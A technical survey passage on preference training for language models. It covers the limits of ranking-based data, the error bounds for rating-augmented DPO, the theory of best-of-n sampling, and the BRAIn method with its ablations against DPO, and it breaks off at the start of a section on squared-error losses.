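Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in medical advice on one prompt, and model B has better spelling and style on the other two, so model B wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each of the other improvements is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall. If the medical correction were worth only 0.1, the comparison results would be the same, but model B would be better overall.

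The theorem depends on a limited choice of policies. If some available policy gave the best answer to every prompt, a complete ranking would be enough to find it. In practice, the policy's capacity and the KL penalty usually rule this out, so training has to accept worse answers to some prompts to get better answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the DPO loss on 100 validation examples during a training run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell. Noisy labels or poor generalisation could explain some of these increases, so the figure is only a rough sign of how often such trade-offs occur.

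The theorem applies to RLHF as well as to DPO. The two developers in the proof would train identical reward models, so matching the reward model's gaps would not help either of them. They would need new information about the size of each improvement. Whitfill and Slocum propose to get this by asking labellers how much money each improvement would be worth. They prove that if these valuations are accurate and cover every pair, maximising the fitted reward always gives the best available policy.

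### What noisy labels can reveal

In the theorem, the better answer wins every comparison. Real labellers are less consistent, and if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, step 3 of the proof fails. Suppose the first developer's reward gap is 3 on $x_1$ and 0.2 on $x_2$, and the second developer's is 0.2 on $x_1$ and 3 on $x_2$. The first developer would choose more consistently on $x_1$ and the second on $x_2$, so with enough repeated comparisons an algorithm could tell them apart and give each the right policy.

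Whitfill and Slocum have two objections to relying on this. One is that how often people choose an answer may not reflect how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, just as they would prefer an answer without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements about the same reward gap.

The other, practical objection is that most pairs are compared only once, so a reward model has to infer the odds from similar pairs. Its estimate therefore depends on how well it identifies which pairs are similar. If it treats the medical correction like an ordinary change of wording, it will assign the two responses an ordinary reward gap.

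Large gaps are hard to measure even with repeated comparisons. If the true gap is $\Delta$ and the better answer wins with probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, the standard error of the estimated gap after $m$ comparisons is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to reduce this error to 0.2.

| True gap | Share of choices for the worse answer | Comparisons needed |
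|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 100 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 550 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3,800 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 550,000 |

When the gap between two answers is large, almost all the information about its size comes from the rare comparisons where the worse answer wins. Each extra unit of reward makes these about 2.7 times rarer. A developer can use fewer comparisons by including answers of intermediate quality and adding up the smaller gaps, since Bradley-Terry gaps are additive. If the dataset contains suitable intermediate answers, measuring a gap of 10 as ten steps of 1 would take about 13,000 comparisons in total for the same precision.

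### Error bounds with and without ratings

The same exponential growth appears in the formal guarantees for preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares training on $N$ labelled pairs with training on the same pairs plus an estimate of each reward gap, which it calls a rating gap. The paper assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $r^*$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$. It scores a policy by its mean reward minus the KL penalty, $J_\beta(\pi)$, and bounds how far the trained policy's score falls below that of the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

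Their bounds depend on two quantities. The first measures coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the answers a policy would write:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that produced the answers in the dataset. The coefficient is 1 if $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ are identical, and larger values mean worse coverage. A policy that always writes an answer that $\pi_{\text{data}}$ writes 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100. The bounds use $C^{\max}$, the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce.

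The second quantity is the rating error, the average squared difference between the true gap and the rating gap for two answers drawn from $\pi_{\text{data}}$:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_{r^*}(x,y,y') - \Delta_{\hat r}(x,y,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Adding a constant to all the ratings for a prompt doesn't change this error, but doubling them does, even though their order stays the same.

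For DPO, which uses only the comparisons, the shortfall is at most

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{C^{\max}\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{DPO}}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{c\,R_{\max}^2\, e^{4R_{\max}} \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a constant and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The important factor is $e^{4R_{\max}}$, which grows exponentially with the maximum reward.

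Theorem 4.3 covers RDPO, a version of DPO that uses the rating gap to shift each pair's target. If the developer gives the ratings the right weight, the shortfall is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{C^{\max}\,\min\{\mathrm{Err}_{\text{DPO}},\ \mathrm{Err}(\hat r)\}}\right).$$

The guarantee is therefore as good as the better of the two sources allows. Accurate ratings improve it, and inaccurate ratings do no harm if they get little weight. But the right weight depends on the rating error, which a developer rarely knows. Changing the weight also changes the strength of the KL penalty in the theorem's objective.

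Theorem 4.4 covers ML-RDPO, which adds a squared error between the implicit gap and the rating gap to the DPO loss. It assumes that each rating gap equals the true gap plus Gaussian noise of variance $V$. The shortfall is then at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^{\max}\,\min\{e^{R_{\max}}R_{\max}^2,\ R_{\max}^2 + V\}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the bound leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term in the minimum comes from the comparisons and is exponential in $R_{\max}$. The second comes from the ratings and is polynomial. With $R_{\max} = 5$ and $V = 1$, the terms are about 3,700 and 26, so the guarantee from comparisons needs about 140 times as many pairs. With $R_{\max} = 10$, it needs about 22,000 times as many. Using the same proof technique, Viano and colleagues also get a polynomial bound for the squared-error loss of Fisch and colleagues,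 which uses ratings alone.

Ratings help so much in theory because their noise does not depend on the size of the gap. If each rating gap has a variance of 1, the average of 25 independent rating gaps has a standard error of 0.2, whether the true gap is 0.2 or 10.

All of these results are upper bounds, which limit how badly a method can do but don't show that it does that badly. The exponent is $4R_{\max}$ in the DPO bound and only $R_{\max}$ in Theorem 4.4, which suggests that the DPO bound is loose. Showing that comparisons need exponentially more data would require a matching lower bound. For offline training, that lower bound is only a conjecture, which Viano and colleagues credit to Das and colleagues. For online training, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm that avoids the exponential dependence. The paper also argues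 that the problem is serious because, for many pairs of answers, people prefer the same one almost every time, which implies a very large $R_{\max}$ under the Bradley-Terry model.

The advantage of ratings also depends on their source. A reward model fitted to the same comparisons adds no new information about the labellers' preferences, so it has to estimate large gaps from the same rare choices. A reward model trained on much more data or a strong independent evaluator could do better. Viano and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume a small rating error for UltraFeedback, a public dataset rated by GPT-4, but their theorems do not establish this.

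### Best-of-n sampling

The strongest theoretical results in favour of rankings concern best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require training the policy. For each prompt, the developer draws $n$ answers from the reference policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Any other scores that ranked the answers in the same order would lead to the same choice.

If there are no ties, best-of-$n$ beats the reference policy with probability $n/(n+1)$. To see why, suppose we draw $n+1$ answers from the reference policy, where best-of-$n$ picks from the first $n$ and the last is the opponent. By symmetry, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability $1/(n+1)$.

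To find the KL divergence, describe each answer by its quantile $u$, the share of the reference policy's answers that score lower. The reference policy spreads its answers evenly between $u=0$ and $u=1$, while the best of $n$ answers has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=4$, this gives a win rate of 80% and a KL divergence of 0.64. Neither number depends on the size of the reward gaps.

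*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that $n/(n+1)$ is an upper bound on the win rate. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large $n$ is. Both formulas are nearly exact when every answer is very unlikely, as with long texts, and $n$ is not too large.

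Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Let $Q_x(y)$ be the quantile of answer $y$. An answer's chance of beating a random reference answer is exactly its quantile, so a policy's win rate is the average of $Q_x(y)$ over the answers it writes. Maximising the win rate under a KL constraint is then the standard RLHF problem with $Q$ in place of $r$, and the solution has the familiar form

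$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c\,Q_x(y)},$$

where $c$ sets how far the policy moves. At the KL divergence of best-of-4, this optimal policy wins about 80.4% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4 itself. The difference is largest at $n=2$, and even there it is less than one percentage point.

This also explains why increasing transformations of the reward don't change the win rate. Doubling or cubing all the scores changes the gaps between them, but the same answers still beat the same others. Each answer's quantile stays the same, and so does the optimal policy.

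Best-of-n uses a lot of compute because it generates $n$ answers for every one it returns. Gui and colleagues therefore trained a language model, Pythia-2.8B, to imitate best-of-8 on TL;DR and HH. Their loss makes the best of eight answers more likely and also sets a target for the difference between the log-ratios of the best and worst answers. The target is $(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} 1/k$, or about 18 for $n=8$, and it comes from the ranking alone. A loss that uses only the order of the answers can therefore have a finite target, although this one is the same for every prompt. DPO runs with a comparable win rate produced much longer answers, in some cases nearly twice the original length. The same reward model ranked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment does not show whether people would have preferred the trained model's answers.

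The formulas so far assume that the reward model ranks answers correctly. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) allow for mistakes. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two answers sampled from the reference policy, counting half a mistake when either the reward model or the true reward, but not both, gives the two answers a tie. They prove that, with a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n's worst-case guarantee on win rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible for methods that only sample from the reference policy and score the samples.

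If $n$ is too large, best-of-n increasingly picks answers that the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block instead draw $N$ answers and return a random one from the top $N/M$, for a fixed $M$, so that drawing more answers doesn't make over-optimisation worse. This method also uses only the order of the scores.

Best-of-n does less well when the goal is mean reward. Huang and colleagues had earlier proved that it is suboptimal for that goal, using examples in which a small set of unlikely answers has a large effect on the mean. Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect the win rate. They also prove that a reward model can make few ordering mistakes and still lead to a policy with a poor mean reward. In a numerical example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal trade-off between mean reward and KL divergence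 until $n$ reaches about 50. The soft version samples one of the $n$ answers with softmax probabilities, which depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, and comes close to the optimum for much smaller $n$.

### Where mean reward and win rate disagree

Mean reward and win rate can rank two policies differently even on a single prompt. Summaries A, B, C and D from before score 2.0, 1.8, 0.0 and −1.0 in the first case and 2.0, 0.0, −0.5 and −1.0 in the second. One policy always writes B, and another writes A half the time and D half the time. Win rate is measured against a reference policy that writes all four equally often, and a tie counts as half a win.

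| Measure | Always B | A or D, half each |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward, first case | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean reward, second case | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Win rate, both cases | 62.5% | 50% |
| Win rate with a Bradley-Terry judge, first case | 69% | 47% |
| Win rate with a Bradley-Terry judge, second case | 49% | 56% |

Always writing B gives a higher mean reward in the first case and a lower one in the second. The summaries are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking isn't enough to find the policy with the higher mean reward. It is enough to find the policy with the higher win rate, because that is always writing B in both cases.

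The last two rows show a limit of this argument. The theory of best-of-n assumes a judge who always picks the answer with the higher reward. If the judge chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities, as the theory of reward models assumes people do, the win rate again depends on the gaps between rewards. In the second case, this judge prefers the policy that mixes A and D. A ranking is therefore enough for win rate only when the judge is consistent.

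Whitfill and Slocum, like Gui and colleagues, start from the observation that consistent comparisons determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation. Gui and colleagues conclude that mean reward is the wrong goal for such data and choose win rate instead. Whitfill and Slocum keep mean reward as the goal and conclude that developers should collect different data. In the medical example, choosing the model that wins more prompts would select model B and leave the dangerous advice in place. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is unsuitable when rewards have an absolute scale, because a small win and a large win should then count differently.

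The impossibility theorem assumes that the developer wants the highest mean reward across prompts, and the bounds of Viano and colleagues add a KL penalty to that goal. The near-optimality results for best-of-n instead assume that the developer wants the highest win rate within each prompt and weights every prompt equally.

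## How does BRAIn use the reward model's full form, and what did it gain?

When the goal is mean reward with a KL penalty, the size of the reward gaps determines the optimal policy. DPO-sft has this goal but trains on labels that leave the gaps out. In 2024, Pandey and colleagues at IBM Research introduced BRAIn (Bayesian Reward-conditioned Amortized Inference), which uses the gaps. DPO-sft is a special case of BRAIn, so they could change one method into the other step by step and measure what each step added.

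Pandey and colleagues changed their account of the problem between versions of the paper. In the first version, they objected that SLiC and RRHF use a reward model only to rank answers, which loses "fine-grained information" and ignores the reward model's parametric form, such as Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce. For example, they argued that a pair with a large reward gap matters more for training than a pair with a small one. The abstract of the published version omits this objection. There, they start from *distribution matching*, a family of methods that train a policy to reproduce a chosen target distribution, and argue that these methods had little success mainly because their gradient estimates were too noisy. In the slides for their conference talk, they conclude that "variance reduction is key". Their experiments support this later emphasis on reducing variance.

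### The target distribution

Suppose the reference policy writes many answers to a prompt, and a judge marks each one as good or not good. The answers marked good follow a new distribution, in which better answers are more common than in the reference policy's own. BRAIn trains the policy to write answers directly from this new distribution.

To make this precise, let $G=1$ mean that an answer is good. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of answers that are good:

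$$P(y \mid x, G=1) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(G=1 \mid x,y)}{P(G=1 \mid x)}.$$

In Bayesian terms, the reference policy is the *prior*, the chance that an answer is good is the *likelihood*, and the result is the *posterior*. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had already described preference training this way, with the reward as the evidence. One advantage they saw is that this view separates two kinds of failure. A developer can choose the wrong target distribution, for instance by ignoring the reward gaps, or choose the right one but approximate it poorly, for instance because the gradients are too noisy.

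The formula needs a link between the reward and the chance that an answer is good. The link depends on how the developers trained the reward model, which is why its parametric form matters. If they trained it as a classifier that labels single answers good or bad, the chance is $\sigma(r(x,y))$. If they trained it on comparisons, they assumed the Bradley-Terry model. Pandey and colleagues write that model in terms of goodness,

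$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{P(G=1 \mid x,y_1)}{P(G=1 \mid x,y_1) + P(G=1 \mid x,y_2)},$$

and compare it with the version in terms of scores. The two agree if

$$\frac{P(G=1 \mid x,y_1)}{P(G=1 \mid x,y_2)} = e^{\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}.$$

The same two scores can therefore imply different targets. Summaries A and B, from the first section, score 2.0 and 1.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A is 1.22 times as likely to be good as B. If the scores came from a classifier, the summaries would have an 88% and an 86% chance of being good, so A would be only 1.03 times as likely to be good as B. A ranking loss would treat the two cases the same way.

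With a Bradley-Terry reward model, an answer's chance of being good is proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, so the posterior is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$. This posterior is the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the standard objective with $\beta = 1$. BRAIn and PPO therefore have the same target, although Pandey and colleagues derive it without mentioning reward maximisation.

### Importance weights

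PPO minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is an average over the policy's own answers. BRAIn minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is an average over answers from the posterior. Both are zero only when the policy equals the posterior. Minimising BRAIn's divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

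which is ordinary fine-tuning on answers sampled from the posterior.

RSO approximates such samples by rejecting most of its candidates, which wastes computation. BRAIn keeps every candidate and gives each one a weight, a technique called *importance sampling*:

1. Draw $n$ answers to a prompt from a sampling distribution $q$, which is the reference policy at the start of training.
2. Give answer $y_i$ the raw weight $w_i = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y_i)} / q(y_i \mid x)$. The weight is large if the posterior would produce the answer more often than $q$ does.
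3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one. Call the result the answer's *target share*, $t_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$.
4. Train the policy to maximise $\sum_i t_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$.

The partition function is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in step 3 and doesn't need to be known. If $q$ is the reference policy, the first and last factors in step 2 also cancel, and the target shares are the softmax of the rewards. For A and B alone, these shares are 0.55 and 0.45.

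The "amortized inference" in BRAIn's name means that the method generates many answers during training, so the finished policy, unlike best-of-$n$, needs to generate only one for each prompt.

### The self-normalised baseline

Every target share is positive, so the procedure above raises the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones. Suppose a prompt has 32 sampled answers with equal scores. There is nothing to learn from them, but the update still makes each one more likely by taking probability from answers that were not sampled. These changes average out over enough samples, but they are noise in any one batch, and Pandey and colleagues found that they made training very slow.

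A common remedy in reinforcement learning is to subtract a *baseline*, a quantity whose average is zero but whose random error resembles the error in the gradient. BRAIn uses the fact that a policy's probabilities always sum to one, which implies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

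Pandey and colleagues estimate this average from the same $n$ answers, again with normalised importance weights. Define the *policy share* of an answer as

$$s_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/q(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/q(y_j \mid x)}.$$

The estimate $\sum_i s_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is rarely exactly zero for a particular sample. Subtracting it from the gradient leaves

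$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (t_i - s_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Each answer's weight is now its target share minus its policy share. Training makes an answer more likely if its policy share is below its target share, and less likely if it is above. With 32 equally good answers and an untrained policy, both shares are 1/32 and the policy doesn't change.

Normalising the weights within a small sample introduces a bias, and a biased gradient can lead training to the wrong policy. Pandey and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen here. The gradient of $\log s_i$ is

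$$\nabla_\theta \log s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \sum_j s_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x).$$

Multiplying by $t_i$ and summing over $i$ gives the BRAIn gradient, since the target shares sum to one. The update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the direction that reduces

$$D_n = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n t_i \log \frac{t_i}{s_i}\right],$$

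which is the KL divergence between the two sets of shares, averaged over all possible samples.

They also prove that $D_n$ is zero only if the policy equals the posterior. If the two differ, the policy produces some answer $y_+$ less often than the posterior does and another answer $y_-$ more often. A sample with one copy of $y_+$ and $n-1$ copies of $y_-$ then has different target and policy shares, so its divergence is positive. The proof assumes that $q$ can produce every answer that the posterior can.

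This guarantee relies on averaging over all possible samples. For a fixed set of samples, BRAIn shares a weakness with DPO. If the probabilities of all the sampled answers to a prompt fall by the same factor, the policy shares stay the same and so does the loss, and the missing probability can go to answers outside the sample. BRAIn is less likely than DPO to cause this, because its target shares are never zero, so no answer's probability has to vanish.

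Periodic resampling also helps. In each round of training, BRAIn samples answers to a new set of prompts, stores their scores and target shares, and takes multiple gradient steps on everything collected so far. It then replaces $q$ with the current policy, so the next round's samples include whatever the policy has started to generate. This takes less compute than fully online training because the policy generates new answers only once per round.

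### Earlier distribution-matching methods

Before BRAIn, distribution matching was mostly used for other purposes, such as steering a model's topic or sentiment, or making half of its texts about people mention women. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) introduced GDC, which weights each sampled text by its target probability, known up to a constant, divided by its sampling probability. GDC replaces its sampling distribution with the current policy whenever the policy is closer to the target than that distribution is, but it does not use a baseline.

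Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, pointed out that these gradients are as noisy as those of ordinary reinforcement learning, and added a baseline. If $P(y)$ is the unnormalised target and $Z$ its partition function, the weight in their version, often called GDC++, is

$$\frac{P(y)}{q(y)} - Z\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}.$$

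The baseline improved stability, especially with small batches. It requires an estimate of the partition function $Z$, which is manageable when one target applies to the whole task, because every sample in the run can contribute. In preference training, each prompt has its own $Z$, which a developer would have to estimate from a few dozen answers. BRAIn normalises both terms within the sample, so it needs no separate estimate.

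### DPO-sft as a special case

BRAIn becomes DPO-sft if it samples two answers per prompt, always samples them from the reference policy, and replaces the softmax with an *argmax*, which gives all the weight to the higher-scoring answer. A softmax becomes an argmax as its temperature approaches zero. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), which applies the same kind of target to image generators and robots, calls this limit "winner-take-all selection".

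The proof takes four steps:

1. With an argmax, the target share is 1 for the winner $y_w$ and 0 for the loser $y_l$.
2. The loser's term in the divergence is then zero, and the winner's is $\log(1/s_w)$, so the loss on the pair is $-\log s_w$.
3. Since $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio $\pi_\theta/q$ for each answer is $e^{\rho_\theta(y)}$, where $\rho_\theta$ is the log-ratio from the first section. The winner's policy share is therefore
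$$s_w = \frac{e^{\rho_\theta(y_w)}}{e^{\rho_\theta(y_w)} + e^{\rho_\theta(y_l)}} = \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big).$$
4. The loss is $-\log \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)$, which is the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$.

The result covers only $\beta = 1$, and developers often run DPO with smaller values. It does show that DPO already includes BRAIn's baseline, since the policy share is part of the DPO loss. Keeping the softmax and making only the other two changes gives DPO with soft labels.

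The pair A and B illustrates the difference between argmax and softmax. Their scores differ by 0.2. Suppose the policy's implicit reward gap between them has reached 1.0, so A's policy share is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$. DPO's target share for A is 1, so the weight on A is $1 - 0.73 = +0.27$, and training makes A still more likely relative to B. BRAIn's target share is $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$, so the weight is $0.55 - 0.73 = -0.18$, and training makes A less likely relative to B. The table gives the weight on A at other stages, and B always gets the opposite weight.

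| Policy's implicit gap | Weight on A, DPO | Weight on A, BRAIn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 1.0 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| 5.0 | +0.01 | −0.44 |

BRAIn also starts training with a much smaller weight than DPO on A and B, because the two are nearly tied. For a pair whose scores differ by 3, BRAIn's first weight would be +0.45, nine times its first weight for A and B. DPO starts at +0.50 on both pairs. BRAIn therefore gives more weight to clear preferences, as the first version of the paper recommended.

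With more than two answers, the size of the gaps between their rewards can determine whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Among the four summaries from earlier, B ranks second in both cases. Its starting weight is +0.16 in the first case, where it is nearly as good as A, and −0.14 in the second, where A is far better.

### What BRAIn gained on HH and TL;DR

For TL;DR, Pandey and colleagues used a summarisation model and a Bradley-Terry reward model released by the research group CarperAI. For HH, the reference policy was a fine-tuned Llama-7B, and the reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters. They trained small add-on modules instead of all the policy's weights, which saves memory.

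BRAIn, DPO-sft and RSO each had 32 sampled answers per prompt. BRAIn compared all 32 together, while the other two used 16 separate pairs. Plain DPO learned from the human comparisons. Pandey and colleagues tested each policy every 1,000 training steps and kept the version with the best win rate on validation prompts.

The win rates below are against the datasets' reference answers, with Mixtral-8x7B again as the independent judge. The margins of error are at most 1.3 points.

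| Task and judge | DPO-sft | RSO | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, reward model | 87.4% | 84.6% | 95.4% |
| HH, independent judge | 66.7% | 67.2% | 74.4% |
| TL;DR, reward model | 90.9% | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| TL;DR, independent judge | 60.6% | 60.4% | 64.7% |

BRAIn leads on both tasks under both judges. It improves by about 8 points on HH and 4 on TL;DR under the independent judge, so the higher reward did not come only from exploiting the reward model's errors. RSO, which uses the scores to choose its samples but not to label them, did no better than DPO-sft under the independent judge, whereas Liu and colleagues found that RSO won on both tasks.

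Pandey and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare BRAIn's answers directly with those of each other method, on 500 prompts per task.

| BRAIn against | HH: wins, ties, losses | TL;DR: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.0%, 31.6%, 21.4% | 42.1%, 19.6%, 38.3% |
| DPO-sft | 45.4%, 34.4%, 20.2% | 45.2%, 18.9%, 35.9% |
| RSO | 44.2%, 35.5%, 20.3% | 45.1%, 17.6%, 37.3% |

On HH, BRAIn won about twice as often as it lost. The figures for DPO add up to only 97%, so at least one must be wrong, but BRAIn's lead is too large for this to matter. The evidence on TL;DR is weaker. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between wins and losses is about 4 points. BRAIn's lead over DPO is 3.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead over DPO-sft is 9.3 points, a little more than two standard errors.

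Pandey and colleagues used the same optimiser settings for all the methods on a task, and do not describe a separate search for the best settings for DPO-sft or RSO. DPO's results can depend on $\beta$ in particular, so BRAIn's lead over a well-tuned baseline might be smaller.

### How much of the gain came from the gaps?

The most informative experiment starts from DPO-sft on HH and reverses the three changes from the proof one at a time.

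| Training method | Reward model | Independent judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-sft: 16 pairs, argmax | 87.4% | 66.7% |
| 16 pairs, softmax | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| All 32 answers together, softmax | 93.3% | 73.9% |
| BRAIn: the same, with updated samples | 95.4% | 74.4% |

The soft-label experiment described earlier replaces the argmax with a softmax. This is the only step that adds the size of the reward gaps without changing anything else, and it accounts for about 2.6 of the 7.7 points that BRAIn gained under the independent judge.

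Comparing all 32 answers together added another 4.6 points, the largest gain of any step. But this step raises the number of pairs from 16 to 496, which gives BRAIn both more comparisons and more reward gaps to use. A ranking of all 32 answers would contain the same comparisons without the gaps. Separating the two effects would require training a ranking loss on that full ranking, for instance with the Plackett-Luce version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derived. Pandey and colleagues didn't run this test. They set the Plackett-Luce version aside because the datasets behind many public reward models do not fit its assumptions for more than two answers.

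A related experiment suggests that BRAIn doesn't need many answers per prompt. Pandey and colleagues retrained models on HH with BRAIn and DPO-sft, using 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per prompt. BRAIn's win rate under the training reward model rose up to eight answers and then levelled off, while DPO-sft's kept rising slowly. Eight answers make 28 possible pairs, so most of the 496 pairs in a sample of 32 seem to add little for BRAIn.

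The last step, sampling from the updated policy, raised the win rate by 2.1 points under the reward model but by only 0.5 under the independent judge. The 0.5-point gain is well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that the fresh samples improved the policy's answers. On TL;DR, Pandey and colleagues tested only this step, which raised the win rate under the reward model by 1.7 points.

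These margins of error reflect only the number of test prompts. Results can also differ between training runs of the same method, so the 2.6-point gain from the softmax is less certain than the margins alone would indicate.

### How much came from the baseline?

Removing the baseline had a much larger effect than removing the gaps. When Pandey and colleagues removed the baseline by setting every policy share to zero, BRAIn's win rate under the training reward model fell from 95.4% to 58.3% on HH and from 95.2% to 61.1% on TL;DR. This version still made full use of the gaps, but on HH it did 29 points worse than DPO-sft, which has the baseline and ignores the gaps, suggesting that the size of the gaps helps little when the gradient is too noisy.

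The version without a baseline has nearly the same target, so it might have caught up with more training. Pandey and colleagues describe its problem as slow convergence. For this test they report only results judged by the reward model, but a difference of more than 30 points is too large to come from the choice of judge alone.

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models that produce text by gradually removing noise. It uses the same direction of KL divergence as BRAIn and reports that training can fail when batches are small. It proposes subtracting a baseline from the weights as one remedy.

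A baseline is not always necessary, though. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, fine-tuned models on answers weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, with no baseline and therefore no negative weights. With a version of GPT-4 as the judge and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct as the starting model, their method won 71% of comparisons with the preferred answers in the HH test data, while DPO won 49%. This may have worked because they trained on an existing preference dataset, and fine-tuning on good answers from elsewhere can teach a model something even if every weight is positive. BRAIn's first samples come from the reference policy itself, so the model learns nothing from raising the probability of all of them equally.

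Negative weights are less of a risk when each answer has a finite target, as in BRAIn. There, the weight on an answer turns positive again once its policy share falls below its target share, and the loss can never fall below zero. Du and colleagues argue that negative weights are dangerous because a loss that rewards lowering an answer's probability has no minimum. Their argument fairly describes what can happen to the losing answer in DPO.

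*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) tests the form of the update more cleanly. Its method, TPO, also weights each answer by its target share minus its policy share, but it measures change from the most recent policy instead of a fixed reference. In one experiment, small networks learned to copy a sequence in reverse and received a reward only if the whole output was correct. On sequences of length 10, TPO had an error rate of 7.4%, while a standard policy-gradient method with the same number of candidate outputs per prompt and the same scoring rule failed on more than 99%. Both methods had the same kind of reward information, so the difference came from how they turned it into an update. The benefit was smaller on an easier task, the school-level maths problems in GSM8K, where TPO and the widely used method GRPO both ended at about 85% to 87%.

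Unlike BRAIn, TPO standardises the scores for each prompt before computing the target shares, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Kaddour does this so that the units of the reward don't matter, so scores of 1, 0 and −1 lead to the same target as scores of 100, 0 and −100. With three or more answers, this preserves the relative spacing of the scores but not their overall spread. With two, it preserves only their order. Scores of 2.0 and 1.8 become +1 and −1, and so do scores of 2.0 and −5. If the current policy is equally likely to write either answer, the target share of the better one is 0.88 in both cases. Kaddour acknowledges that a tiny difference in score can produce a very sharp target when all the other scores are equal.

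## Which other losses aim at the size of the reward gap?

BRAIn matches the policy's shares of a set of answers to shares computed from the reward. Several other methods compare the gaps themselves. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, write

$$\Delta_r = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \Delta_\theta = \beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(y_1) - \rho_\theta(y_2)\big]$$

for the reward gap and the policy's implicit gap.

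### Squared error

The simplest choice is the squared-error loss of Fisch and colleagues, known as distilled DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_r - \Delta_\theta)^2\big].$$

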